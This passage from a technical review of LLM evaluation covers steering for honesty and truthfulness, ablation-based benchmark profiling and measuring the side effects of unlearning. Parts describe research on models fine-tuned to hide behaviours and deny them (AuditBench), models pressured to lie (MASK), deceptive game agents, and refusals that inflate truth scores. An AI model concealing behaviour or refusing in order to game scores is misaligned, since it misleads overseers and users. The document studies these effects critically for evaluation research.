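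Other methods steer only the tokens that seem to need it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski et al., 2026) trains a classifier to separate activations from honest and dishonest responses, and steers only the tokens on the dishonest side of the boundary. One of its methods moves these tokens to a fixed point on the honest side. Another, called mirroring, moves each token in proportion to its distance from the boundary, so tokens near the boundary barely change.

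### What steering offers that a weight change does not

Steering is reversible because setting the steering coefficient α to 0 restores the original model exactly. Researchers therefore don't need to ask whether the old behaviour would come back, as they do with unlearning.

A researcher can double the steering strength, halve it or make it negative, and see whether the benchmark score changes with it. A fine-tuned model gives one or two points on a curve of score against the strength of the attribute, and each new point takes more training.

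The steered and unsteered models share every weight, so any difference between them comes from the vector. The vector may still change more than the intended attribute, and a strong one pushes activations to values that no ordinary text would produce.

Steering also can't delete anything the model has stored, so on a test of knowledge it mainly changes what the model expresses. When Chen and colleagues steered a model towards refusal, for example, it could still pick out many of the right answers. Honesty, however, is a disposition about what a model expresses, so a vector that reliably made a model say what it believes would arguably have made it more honest.

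### Scoring TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA consists of questions, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, that some people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Researchers score it in two main ways.

The first is multiple choice. In the single-answer version, MC1, each question has one true option and several false ones, and the model gets the point if it gives the true option the highest probability. In the multiple-answer version, MC2, several options can be true, and the score is

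MC2 = P(true options) / [P(true options) + P(false options)].

If a model gives two true options probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01, and two false options 0.04 and 0.02, its MC2 score is 0.04 / 0.10, or 40 percent. The model doesn't write an answer in either multiple-choice version, so it can't earn points by declining to answer.

The second way is to let the model write an answer, then use one judge model to check whether it is truthful and another to check whether it is informative. Researchers usually report a combined score, truth × info.

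In *REAL*, Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested steering with multiple-choice questions on seven Llama and Qwen models. They trained a small neural network on each attention head to find the heads whose activations best distinguish true answers from false ones, and steered those. This raised MC1 accuracy in all seven models, by 3.3 to 12.4 points. ITI, which they tested for comparison, raised it in three models and lowered it in four, with the largest drop in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from 40.2 to 24.5 percent. They suspect that ITI works poorly with the type of attention that newer models use.

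Wang and colleagues tested six models on written answers. Their method groups the activations into clusters and picks a different vector for each input. The better version of the method raised the combined score in every model, by between 2 points (Mistral 7B, from 77.7 to 79.8 percent) and 29 points (Gemma2 2B, from 27.9 to 57.2 percent). They report an average relative gain of 34 percent, but without Gemma2 2B, whose score doubled, the average would be about 20 percent.

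Combined truth and informativeness scores from different papers are not comparable. Wang and colleagues report 56.7 percent for unsteered Llama2 7B, while Zhan and colleagues report 1.75 percent for what looks like the same model. The two teams used different judge models. Zhan and colleagues also multiply the average truth score by the average informativeness score, whereas the figures from Wang and colleagues are consistent with counting the share of answers that pass both judges.

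### "I have no comment"

A model that answers every question with "I have no comment" never says anything false, so the truth judge will pass all of its answers. Its truth score will be 100 percent and its informativeness score will be zero. Steering can push a model partway toward this behavior.

The table shows how a hypothetical model answers 100 questions, first without steering and then with each of four possible effects of steering. We assume the truth judge marks every refusal as truthful.

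| | True answers | False answers | "I have no comment" | Truth score | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 60 | 25 | 15 | 75% | 85% | 60% |
| 20 false answers become true | 80 | 5 | 15 | 95% | 85% | 80% |
| 20 false answers become refusals | 60 | 5 | 35 | 95% | 65% | 60% |
| 10 true and 10 false answers become refusals | 50 | 15 | 35 | 85% | 65% | 50% |
| Every answer becomes a refusal | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

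The second and third rows have the same truth score, although the model in the second row corrected its mistakes and the model in the third stopped answering. In the fourth row, the truth score rises by 10 points even though the model gives fewer true answers. The truth score measures how rarely a model says something false, so it depends on both what the model gets right and how willing it is to answer.

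Wang and colleagues got a result close to the fourth row when they applied ITI to Llama3 8B. The truth score rose from 89.1 to 94.9 percent, informativeness fell from 79.2 to 72.4, and the share of answers that passed both judges fell slightly, from 68.9 to 68.1. An improvement can also leave the truth score almost unchanged. With ITI on Gemma2 9B, the truth score went from 85.3 to 86.1 percent, but the share that passed both judges rose from 58.5 to 77.0 because the model gave many more informative answers.

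Their results for Llama2 7B show how much the ranking of methods can depend on the score used. The last column is the share of informative answers that were true, calculated from the other columns. SEA edits activations by projection instead of adding a vector.

| Method | Truth score | Informative | Both | True, among informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 93.7% | 63.0% | 56.7% | 90% |
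| ITI | 95.7% | 54.9% | 50.9% | 93% |
| CAA | 92.4% | 83.0% | 75.7% | 91% |
| SEA | 98.2% | 89.1% | 87.3% | 98% |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 92.9% | 84.8% | 78.5% | 93% |

ITI ranks second by truth score but last by the share of answers that pass both judges. The unsteered model beats two of the steered ones by truth score. Of the unsteered model's answers, 6.3 percent were false, 37.0 percent were uninformative, and 56.7 percent passed both judges. These shares add up to 100 percent, so virtually every uninformative answer must have counted as true. The shares for the other five unsteered models also add up to 100 percent, to within a point.

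Wang and colleagues attribute ITI's result to a rise in refusals, to 31 percent of Llama2 7B's answers. But in their own breakdown, refusals fell from 36.5 percent before steering to 30.6 percent after, while uninformative answers of all kinds rose from 37.0 to 45.1 percent. Searching the answers only for stock phrases like "I have no comment" would have missed this rise.

Truthfulness may not be a single region in a model's activations. Confident assertions, careful hedges and refusals are all truthful, and a single steering vector may push the model toward whichever of these it produces most easily, which is often refusal in a chat-trained model.

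The combined score is also flawed because it gives zero to both false answers and admissions of ignorance. In the third row of the invented table, the model replaced 20 falsehoods with refusals, but its combined score stayed at 60 percent. If it didn't know those answers, most people would call that an improvement in honesty. Reporting the shares of true, false and uninformative answers separately avoids having to decide how to score a refusal.

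### How the score changes with strength

If a benchmark measures truthfulness and steering with a vector makes the model more truthful, the score should rise steadily with steering strength, at least over a modest range. Steering in the opposite direction should lower it. Scores on two truthfulness benchmarks should change in similar ways as the strength varies, while the score on a benchmark of something else should stay the same.

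Zhan and colleagues measured MC1 accuracy on Llama2-7B-Chat at seven strengths, steering 48 heads each time.

| Strength | ITI | Zhan and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unsteered) | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| 1 | 30.5% | 32.5% |
| 5 | 34.5% | 35.6% |
| 10 | 35.2% | 36.1% |
| 15 | 32.1% | 37.0% |
| 20 | 26.1% | 42.8% |
| 25 | 23.5% | 40.6% |
| 30 | 21.9% | 35.6% |

Both curves rise and then fall. We would expect the rise if the vector affects truthfulness and the test responds to it. The fall probably comes from damage to the model, since nothing suggests that too much truthfulness makes a model less truthful. With ITI at strength 30, the model did worse than with no steering, and steering all 1,024 heads lowered accuracy to 17.8 percent.

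Testing a single strength can therefore be misleading. A researcher who tested ITI only at strength 20 would conclude that truthfulness steering lowers the score. One who tried all seven strengths on the same questions and reported the best result would overstate the gain, because the best of seven noisy results is usually partly due to luck.

Zhan and colleagues also steered in both directions on multiple-choice questions about other dispositions. On questions about survival instinct, the average probability that Llama2-7B-Chat gave to answers matching the trait was 0.534 without steering, 0.322 at strength −1 and 0.618 at +1. When they steered the five layers their method ranked least relevant, the probability fell in both directions, to 0.355 and 0.490, which suggests that steering disrupted the model. For corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, steering the relevant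 layers produced scores in the expected order, but they ranged only from 0.478 to 0.506, a very small difference on 50 test questions.

The other half of the prediction, that unrelated scores stay unchanged, often fails. In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards truthfulness and three other dispositions, using the strength that did best on each, then gave the steered models ordinary tests. The table includes LoRA fine-tuning as a comparison. Communication Steering and DISCO-Q add vectors inside the attention heads. SKOP, the paper's own method, is a modified DISCO-Q.

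| Method | TruthfulQA (truth × info) | School arithmetic (GSM8K) | Science questions (ARC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 46.1% | 75.2% | 66.3% |
| LoRA | 55.4% | 29.0% | 38.5% |
| CAA | 76.8% | 14.0% | 25.0% |
| Communication Steering | 81.6% | 10.2% | 15.8% |
| DISCO-Q | 66.1% | 22.5% | 34.2% |
| SKOP | 65.9% | 66.6% | 65.0% |

The arithmetic and science scores are averages over the four kinds of steering, so the models steered for truthfulness may have done better than the averages. But even if the other three Communication Steering models had got every arithmetic question wrong, the truthful one could have scored at most 4 × 10.2, or about 41 percent, compared with 75 before steering.

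Oddly, the method with the best TruthfulQA score seems to have damaged reasoning the most. Either truthful answers to these questions need little reasoning, or part of the gain comes from a style of answering that the judges like. DISCO-Q and SKOP have almost the same TruthfulQA score, but the model kept most of its arithmetic ability under SKOP, so the first 20 points of improvement didn't depend on the damage. It is unclear whether the next 15 did.

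Luo and colleagues trace much of the damage to attention. A few tokens usually get most of the attention in each head, and steering shifts some of it to less useful tokens. For example, under one kind of steering, a model's answer claimed that the price of a pizza was missing when it was in the question. SKOP removes the part of the steering vector that causes this shift. This damage should matter less on TruthfulQA, whose questions are short, than on a problem with several quantities to track.

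### Honesty on the MASK benchmark

An honest model can do badly on TruthfulQA if it believes a misconception. The MASK benchmark tries to separate honesty from accuracy. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (Góral, Winkels and Basart, 2025) describes each MASK item as containing a proposition, a prompt that pressures the model to say something false, and a neutral question about what the model believes. A judge model converts both replies into the same set of labels. The model counts as honest if its statement under pressure agrees with its stated belief, whether or not that belief is correct.

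Herbster and colleagues used steering to raise Qwen3.6-27B's MASK score from 63.2 percent to between 76.0 and 78.8 percent, depending on the method. Góral and colleagues worked with smaller models and compared steering at a single layer with spreading the steering over many layers, strongest in the middle and weaker towards both ends.

| Model | Unsteered | Steered at one layer | Steered across layers |
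|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B (Herbster and colleagues) | 53.6% | 75.5–81.2% | not tested |
| Qwen3.6-27B (Herbster and colleagues) | 63.2% | 76.0–78.8% | not tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Góral and colleagues) | 20.8% | below 38.0% | 38.0% |
| Mistral-7B (Góral and colleagues) | 18.9% | 40.7% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (Góral and colleagues) | 27.0% | 24.4% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B (Góral and colleagues) | 23.4% | 20.9% | 30.1% |

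Steering two Qwen models at a single layer lowered their scores, while spreading the steering across layers raised them. In two models, Góral and colleagues also kept the total strength constant and changed only how they divided it among the layers. A smooth division did better than random, uniform or block-shaped ones. A flat or falling score may therefore mean only that the researcher steered in the wrong place, so it is worth confirming with another test that the model's honesty changed before concluding that the benchmark is at fault.

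Herbster and colleagues came closer to doing this. They built their vector from 50 scenarios in which the model has made a specific mistake, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. The two prompts in each pair were identical except for a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. They chose the layer and strength on 112 further scenarios, where they knew what the model should disclose, before running MASK. Góral and colleagues chose their settings on a quarter of MASK and reported scores on all of it, which probably inflates their scores slightly.

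### What else could raise an honesty score

If a MASK scorer counts a refusal as honest because it contradicts nothing, steering could raise the score by making the model refuse more often, as it does with the truth score on TruthfulQA. Herbster and colleagues define their score as the share of honest answers but don't specify how they treat evasive ones. Their own scenarios are stricter, since the judge gives only 45 to 59 points out of 100 for non-committal avoidance and at least 90 for full disclosure. In these scenarios, Llama-3.3-70B averaged 24 when instructed to deflect and 62 to 77 with steering. The steered scores are above the range for avoidance, which suggests that steering did more than make the model evasive, but they are well below the 93 that the model scored when told to be honest.

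A model that pays less attention to its instructions will also ignore an instruction to lie. Herbster and colleagues found some evidence of this effect. When they steered only the tokens Llama generated, and not the prompt, honesty on their scenarios reached only 38 to 42. They think that steering the prompt weakens the malicious instructions before the model starts to write. The vector could therefore be making the model more honest or making it pay less attention to its instructions.

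Qwen3.6-27B gives the better evidence on honesty. Two of the three steering methods left its scores on general tests, including one of open-ended instruction following, close to those of the unsteered model. One of these two methods raised its MASK score by 15 points and lowered its MMLU score by only about 0.6 points. On Llama, the same method lowered MMLU from 82.2 to 65.8 percent, while mirroring lowered it by about 3 points and still raised MASK from 53.6 to 75.5.

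Tests without any instruction to lie are more informative. AuditBench consists of models fine-tuned to hide a behaviour and deny it when asked, and an AI investigator has to discover the behaviour. The investigator succeeded 42 to 44 percent of the time without steering, and 83 to 91 percent of the time when it could use Herbster and colleagues' vector. Since the concealment came from training, a weaker response to the prompt can't easily explain the improvement. With the steering tool that came with AuditBench, the investigator succeeded only 35 to 39 percent of the time, so not every "honesty" vector has this effect.

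Herbster and colleagues also tested the same vector in Among Us, a game in which a few impostors must deceive the other players. When they steered only the impostors, the other players' win rate rose from 49 percent to 95 percent with one method and to 80 percent with mirroring. They attribute the increase to honesty, arguing that neither method measurably harms the model's abilities. But the method that produced 95 percent lowered Llama's MMLU score by 16 points, and impostors that play worse also lose more often, so the 80 percent result is better evidence for the effect of honesty.

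They also fine-tuned Llama on risky financial advice, which caused emergent misalignment and lowered its MASK score to 46.2 percent, about 10 points below an aligned reference. Steering raised the score to between 74.6 and 79.4 percent, well above the reference, but reduced the share of misaligned answers to other questions only from 40.7 percent to between 20.8 and 24.2 percent. Steering therefore improved the MASK score much more fully than it improved general conduct, as we would expect if MASK measures something narrower than general good conduct.

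Steering with a vector built from true and false answers may only make the model sound like the true ones. Multiple choice gives a partial check, because the model can't gain by hedging. Zhan and colleagues tested two models in both formats. With ITI, Llama2-7B-Chat improved on both the multiple-choice score (MC1) and the written truth score, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got worse on both. With their own method, both models improved on both scores. The agreement between formats is evidence against a purely stylistic effect, although both formats use the same questions.

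A more direct check would use a second vector, built from pairs of answers that are equally true but differ in caution. If that vector raised the truth score by as much as the original, the score would be responding to caution. The researcher could also ask the steered model the neutral belief questions from MASK. An increase in honesty should change what the model says under pressure but not the beliefs it reports in answer to those questions.

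Steering the attention heads that Zhan and colleagues selected on TruthfulQA also raised accuracy on MQuAKE and on CLUTRR, a test of reasoning about family relationships. Honesty should do little to help a model with CLUTRR, so part of what the steering changed was probably recall or reasoning. The broader gains are useful for improving a model, but they make the steering weaker evidence that TruthfulQA measures honesty.

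These results suggest that steering can change how often models say what they apparently believe, even on prompts that weren't used to derive the vector, and that MASK scores reflect this change. On TruthfulQA, the same kind of steering appears to affect caution, recall and manner as well as honesty, and the truth score can't separate these effects.

### Refusals of harmful and harmless requests

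Refusal benchmarks have the same weakness as the truth score if they include only harmful requests, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect result. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, therefore measure both the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer and the share of harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses. Their judge model also has a separate label for incomprehensible answers, which keeps a model that steering has reduced to gibberish from looking safe.

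Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no decisions, helps to interpret the pair. It separates how well someone can tell two kinds of case apart from how readily they say yes. Suppose an unsteered model refuses 80 percent of harmful requests and 5 percent of harmless ones. Discrimination is

d′ = z(0.80) − z(0.05) = 0.84 + 1.64 ≈ 2.5,

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Steering then raises refusals of harmful requests to 95 percent. The second score shows what changed.

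| Invented model | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 80% | 5% | 2.5 |
| Steered, and better at recognising harm | 95% | 5% | 3.3 |
| Steered, and only readier to refuse | 95% | 20% | 2.5 |
| Steered, and worse at recognising harm | 95% | 60% | 1.4 |

A benchmark with only harmful requests would give all three steered models the same score. Steering would change the score, so the benchmark would pass a simple causal test, but it couldn't show whether a model had become better at judging requests or just more reluctant to answer them.

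Researchers who steer for other purposes also need both scores, because Li and colleagues found that steering towards traits unrelated to refusal can make models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

Wang and colleagues ran a one-sided test. They steered Llama3 8B away from toxic answers and measured the share of its replies to malicious prompts that a judge marked as safe. The share rose from 74.0 percent to 84.7 percent with one version of their own method, and to 91.7 percent when they steered with a feature from a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that breaks activations down into simpler components. Steering with such a feature for truthfulness had lowered the same model's combined score on TruthfulQA from 68.9 to 61.5 percent, which gives some reason to suspect that this kind of steering disrupts the model. Replies to harmless prompts would show whether the 91.7 percent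 reflects better judgment, more refusals or damaged text.

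## Disabling the parameters tied to an ability

Steering leaves a model's weights unchanged. A more drastic way to weaken an ability is ablation, which means finding the weights the ability seems to depend on and setting them to zero. *Benchmark Profiling* (Kim, Shim et al., 2025) used ablation to check whether popular benchmarks measure the abilities people think they measure. Most research on editing, unlearning or steering models has other goals and tests benchmarks only as a by-product.

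### From an ability to a set of weights

Kim and colleagues worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in five steps.

1. **Choose the abilities.** They adapted ten from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human cognitive abilities. Seven are kinds of reasoning: analogical, commonsense, deductive, inductive, quantitative, spatial and temporal. The others are long-term knowledge recall, contextual recall (finding a detail in a passage) and semantic relationships (working out how the people or things in a passage relate to one another).
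2. **Write questions for each.** A language model, o4-mini, wrote 2,000 four-option questions per ability. A sample question for quantitative reasoning asks how many apples Alice has if she starts with 5, gives 2 away and buys 3 more.
3. **Score the weights.** They fine-tuned a copy of the model on one ability's questions, recorded the gradients and discarded the copy. A gradient is the rate at which the model's loss L changes as a weight θ changes. Each weight's importance is |∂L/∂θ × θ|.
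4. **Disable the top scorers.** In the original model, they set to zero the 1.024 percent of multilayer perceptron (MLP) weights with the highest scores. For this model that is about 58 million weights.
5. **Run the benchmarks.** They gave ten benchmarks to the original model and to each of the ten disabled copies. The Ability Impact Score is the drop in accuracy divided by the original margin over chance, which makes it the chance-corrected drop under another name.

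The importance score estimates how much deleting a weight would change the loss. Setting a weight θ to zero changes it by −θ, so the loss should change by roughly −θ × ∂L/∂θ. A weight of 0.02 with a gradient of 0.5 scores 0.01, while a larger weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.001 scores only 0.0005. The estimate is reliable for a small change to one weight, but the change in loss from deleting 58 million weights at once can be far from the sum of their separate estimates.

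Kim and colleagues tried shares from 0.001 to 4.096 percent and chose 1.024 percent, the smallest that gave a clear signal for each ability. They left the attention weights alone because zeroing the top 1.024 percent of all weights cut accuracy on GSM8K from 77 percent to 9 or 10 percent and made the model write endless repeated calculations.

They also asked ten volunteers, all postgraduates or early-career researchers, to match a sample of the questions to the ten abilities. The volunteers picked the intended ability 92.2 percent of the time, though only 74 percent for the worst-matched ability. This is good evidence that the questions match their intended abilities, but not that the deleted weights carry those abilities.

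### What the profiles look like

If a benchmark measures what its name suggests, disabling the ability in the name should reduce performance on it the most. The table shows whether this holds for six of the ten benchmarks, using Llama's impact scores. The second column is a judgement about what each name implies. NQ-Open consists of factual questions that the model answers without any source text.

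| Benchmark | Ability the name suggests | Its impact score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Quantitative reasoning | 0.060 | Long-term knowledge, 0.091 |
| CommonsenseQA | Commonsense reasoning | 0.026 | Inductive reasoning, 0.064 |
| HellaSwag | Commonsense reasoning | 0.034 | Inductive reasoning, 0.041 |
| LogiQA | Deductive reasoning | 0.019 | Commonsense and temporal reasoning, 0.033 |
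| BIG-Bench Logical Deduction | Deductive reasoning | 0.068 | Quantitative reasoning, 0.069 |
| NQ-Open | Long-term knowledge | 0.086 | Spatial reasoning, 0.094 |

The ability a benchmark is expected to test never ranks first among the abilities it depends on, and on CommonsenseQA it ties for last. GSM8K depends most on long-term knowledge and then on semantic relationships (0.087), while quantitative reasoning ties for sixth. Kim and colleagues conclude that most benchmarks draw on several abilities and that labels such as "math" or "logic" describe them poorly.

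That may be right, but the differences between abilities are small. On GSM8K, the gap between quantitative reasoning and long-term knowledge is 2.4 points of accuracy, or about 32 of 1,319 test questions. If we treat the two runs as independent samples, the standard error of that gap is about 1.8 points. The real error is probably smaller, since both copies answered the same questions, but Kim and colleagues report no uncertainty estimates. The order of the abilities could easily change with another set of questions.

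A broad profile can also be interpreted in two ways. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, the ten scores range only from 0.092 to 0.132. Kim and colleagues take this to mean that programming needs nearly every ability. We would see the same pattern if deleting any 58 million influential weights lowered the model's programming score by about a tenth.

Disabling an ability's parameters raised the score in a few cases. LogiQA, a test of reasoning about short passages, improved slightly when Kim and colleagues disabled long-term knowledge, semantic relationships or quantitative reasoning. They suggest that outside knowledge leads the model to plausible answers that don't follow from the passage. They report a gain of 1 to 2 points, but their impact scores imply much less. The largest gain has an impact score of −0.0098, and a four-option test leaves at most 75 points between chance and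 a perfect score, so the gain cannot exceed about 0.7 points. On WinoGrande the corresponding limit is 0.08 points. With a hundred combinations of ability and benchmark, noise is enough to explain a handful of gains this small.

Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They rescaled each profile and compared the models with Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 for identical profiles. The similarities ranged from 0.53 to 0.89, with a mean of 0.64. They take values above a reference line at 0.5 as a sign of broad agreement, but random profiles usually score higher than that. If we draw ten random values between 0 and 1 for each of two models, rescale them and apply the paper's formula, the similarity averages about 0.8. A mean of 0.64 is therefore little reason to think that the three models share a profile.

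### Disabling arithmetic and losing facts

For two abilities, Kim and colleagues also report the accuracies behind the scores. The shares of accuracy lost in the next table were calculated for this report from those accuracies. Chance accuracy is zero on both benchmarks because the model has to write its answer.

| Disabled ability | GSM8K accuracy | Share lost | NQ-Open accuracy | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
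| Quantitative reasoning | 77.3% → 74.2% | 4.0% | 17.9% → 13.6% | 24.1% |
| Contextual recall | 77.3% → 73.5% | 4.9% | 17.9% → 12.0% | 32.8% |

Disabling the "quantitative reasoning" weights caused a large loss on NQ-Open and almost none on GSM8K. This is surprising because the questions used to find those weights are arithmetic word problems, like GSM8K's, while NQ-Open involves hardly any arithmetic. Disabling contextual recall also caused a large loss on NQ-Open, although its questions come with no passage to recall from.

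These losses disagree with the paper's main table of impact scores, which gives quantitative reasoning 0.060 on GSM8K and 0.070 on NQ-Open. The two sets of figures should match because they use the same formula, and Kim and colleagues do not explain why they differ. NQ-Open lost six times as large a share as GSM8K in the first set, but only slightly more in the table. The prediction fails in both cases, but it is unclear by how much.

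Several things could explain the failure without saying anything about what GSM8K measures.

Deleting weights this way may damage factual recall more than most abilities. Kim and colleagues deleted only MLP weights, and researchers who edit facts usually edit the MLPs because they think much of a model's factual knowledge is stored there. NQ-Open also gives credit only for an exact match, so a model that recalls only part of a name gets no credit. On GSM8K, the model writes out its working and may recover from a mistake.

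The deleted weights may also serve many abilities at once. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, identified the parts of five models that mattered most for each of six tasks, then zeroed them. When the parts were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, zeroing a task's own parts hurt performance on it only 0.7 points more than zeroing another task's parts, or 5.4 points more when the parts were chosen by a different method. With individual neurons, the difference was 27 to 29 points. Single weights are smaller than neurons, so Kim and colleagues could in principle have isolated an ability. But in Li and Subramani's study, the neurons that mattered in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4 percent of those that mattered for a typical example. A list compiled over 2,000 questions may therefore favour weights needed for every question.

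*Decomposing the Basic Abilities of Large Language Models* (2026) compares the gradients from 15 tasks and reports that most weights receive gradients of the same sign from different tasks. Kim and colleagues accept some overlap between abilities and even welcome it, since human abilities also overlap and a profile is meant to show mixtures. However, if the same weights serve arithmetic and recall, disabling them and measuring the loss on NQ-Open can't show which of the two it requires.

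The question format is another possible cause. All 20,000 questions are multiple choice, so fine-tuning on them may highlight weights that help compare four options on any subject. GSM8K and NQ-Open both require written answers. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) finds that whether a model has learned a fact can depend on the task used to test it, and searches for separate sets of weights for the same fact in different tasks. If arithmetic works similarly, the weights for choosing "6" from a list may not be the ones used to solve a GSM8K problem, and disabling them would barely lower the GSM8K score.

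Deletion can also change how a model answers rather than what it can do. In *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages* (2026), zeroing about 16,000 weights that seemed important for mathematics substantially raised a Qwen3 model's GSM8K score, but the gain was marginal under more flexible scoring. The model had apparently begun to follow the layout of the worked examples in its prompt. A small fall in GSM8K score could therefore hide a larger loss of arithmetic ability if the deletion also improved the format of the model's answers.

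An example from Kim and colleagues helps show how hard the damage is to classify. A question asks how many minutes a woman walks in 5 days if she works 8 hours a day and walks for 5 minutes every hour. The original model correctly answered 200. A copy with disabled MLP weights converted 8 hours into 480 minutes, multiplied by 5 to get 2,400, then multiplied by 5 again and answered 12,000. Each multiplication is correct, but the calculation doesn't match what the numbers stand for, which could count as a failure of quantitative reasoning, contextual recall or semantic relationships.

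### How much deletion is too much

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, chose weights by the same product of weight and gradient and found much larger effects. In a Llama model with 3 billion weights, zeroing about 1,500 of them brought average performance close to zero on most of the benchmarks they tried. Performance fell in programming, arithmetic and everyday reasoning. Zeroing the same number of weights chosen by size alone, or by gradient alone, did much less damage.

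This is hard to reconcile with Kim and colleagues' results, where deleting 58 million MLP weights never reduced Llama's margin over chance by more than about a third on any benchmark. Datta and colleagues do not mention restricting deletion to MLP weights, and Kim and colleagues found that deletion does much more damage when it includes attention weights. The two teams also collected gradients differently. Whatever the reason, a weight that scores high on this measure may be one that the whole model relies on. After Datta and colleagues deleted 8,000 weights from a Qwen model, it divided $20 among three siblings instead of four, leaving out the boy who had found the money. That mistake does not show that the deleted weights were specific to dividing money.

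### Two checks that Kim and colleagues do not report

Kim and colleagues report no sham ablation, in which the same number of MLP weights are zeroed at random. Without one, we can't tell how much of the drop on NQ-Open comes from disabling "quantitative reasoning" and how much from zeroing any 58 million weights. Zeroing random weights may be too weak a control, since most weights matter little. A stricter control would zero weights that score equally high on ordinary text.

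The paper also does not report how the disabled copies did on the questions that test each ability. The argument needs this manipulation check. If the copy without "quantitative reasoning" still solved most of the questions about Alice's apples, the small loss on GSM8K would show only that the deletion had failed. If it solved almost none, the same loss would be evidence that a model can do well on GSM8K with little of the ability those questions test.

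Both checks would take little compute. Kim and colleagues needed about half an hour per ability on eight processors to find and delete the weights. They could hold back 500 of each ability's 2,000 questions, then test the ten disabled copies and one random control on all ten held-back sets. Each copy should do worst on the set for its disabled ability, by more than the random control does. A benchmark's profile should not include an ability that fails this test.

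Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) had already run a version of both checks for mathematics in *Math Neurosurgery*, using a different importance score based on weights and activations. In all five models they tested, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, deleting the top-ranked weights for GSM8K questions eliminated arithmetic ability, but also reading comprehension and general knowledge. They then excluded any weight that also ranked highly for a reading test or for MMLU. Deleting the remaining top-ranked GSM8K weights still eliminated GSM8K performance, while the other scores fell only about as much as after random deletions. Multiplying those weights by 1.1, or by 1.01 in the largest model, raised GSM8K accuracy by 4 to 17 percent.

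This is much closer to what a validation experiment needs, because the score moves both ways and the unrelated scores mostly stay the same. But Christ and colleagues found the weights with GSM8K's practice questions and tested the damage on its test questions, so their main result shows that GSM8K scores depend on the weights GSM8K questions use. They do report that the weights generalise to other mathematical tasks. They also tried eight sizes of deletion for each model and reported the one that worked best, which makes the method look better. Kim and colleagues avoided the circularity by writing separate questions for each ability. An experiment would combine the strengths of the two designs if it filtered Kim and colleagues' lists of weights as Christ and colleagues did, then tested each copy on held-back questions.

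## When the intervention changes more than its target

When Kim and colleagues disabled the weights they had linked to quantitative reasoning, the model lost a larger share of its factual recall than of its school arithmetic. The intervention was fat-handed, meaning that it changed causes of the scores other than its target. Unlearning, editing and steering also have such side effects, to varying degrees. Researchers who can't avoid them have to measure them, because otherwise a benchmark can seem to measure an attribute that it doesn't.

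### Why side effects break the inference

The philosopher Scheines, in *The Similarity of Causal Inference in Experimental and Non-Experimental Studies*, sets conditions on an intervention that are much like Woodward and Hitchcock's. It must act directly on the supposed cause, have no direct causal link with the effect, and fully determine how the cause is distributed. Fine-tuning meant to remove a model's knowledge of biology may leave some of the knowledge in place, and it may also affect the score by other routes:

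```
Training → Knowledge of biology → Expression → Score
Training → Habit of refusing → Expression → Score
Training → Letter-picking → Score
```

Only the effect along the top row is evidence that the benchmark measures biology, but the score combines all three.

Scheines thinks a side effect is manageable if it affects the score through a variable the researcher has measured. For example, a researcher could compare copies of a model that pick letters equally well, to see whether those with less biology knowledge still score lower. A side effect that changes the score directly invalidates the inference, because the researcher has nothing to hold fixed. In a language model, every side effect presumably acts through some variable, so in practice the ones that invalidate the inference are those nobody has a test for.

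Leaving some of the knowledge in place matters less if the causes combine linearly. Suppose an intervention changes a model's knowledge by α, and each unit of knowledge is worth β points. The score changes by αβ, and dividing by α gives β. If the intervention also changes the score by δ through another route, the same division gives

(αβ + δ) / α = β + δ/α.

Suppose a model's biology knowledge contributes 40 points to its score, and training removes half of that knowledge (α = −0.5). The score should fall by 20 points. If training also damages the model's ability to pick the letter of its chosen answer, and this lowers the score by another 10 points, the researcher sees a fall of 30 and concludes that the knowledge contributed 60. If the knowledge contributed nothing, the same damage would still make it appear to contribute 20.

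Eronen wrote in a 2018 version of *Causal discovery and the problem of psychological interventions* that no conceptual tools existed for drawing causal conclusions from interventions that are both soft and fat-handed. The formula accounts for softness, at least in linear cases, but a researcher still needs an estimate of δ.

### TRIAGE and its two internal measures

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) measures side effects by comparing a forget set, an adjacent set and a general set. For WMDP, the forget set covers hazardous biology and cybersecurity, and the general set is Wikipedia text. Comparing only the forget and general sets would miss damage to the model's knowledge of ordinary biology.

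On each set, they measure how far unlearning changed the model internally. Their main measure, CoFi (short for Concept Fisher), starts from how sensitive the loss L is to each weight θᵢ:

Fᵢ = average of (∂L/∂θᵢ)² over the texts in the set.

They calculate this for the original and the unlearned model, treat each set of values as a vector, and report the length of the difference between the two vectors as a percentage of the original vector's length. Suppose a model had two weights with sensitivities of 4 and 3, and unlearning changed them to 4 and 0. The difference has length 3 and the original vector has length 5, so the shift is 60 percent.

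The second measure, CHess, uses the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly each slope changes as its weight changes. The curvature is estimated by nudging all the weights slightly in random directions and comparing the slopes on either side. On Llama-3.1-8B, CHess shows a shift of 22 to 29 percent even for methods that barely affect the model, so small differences in it mean little.

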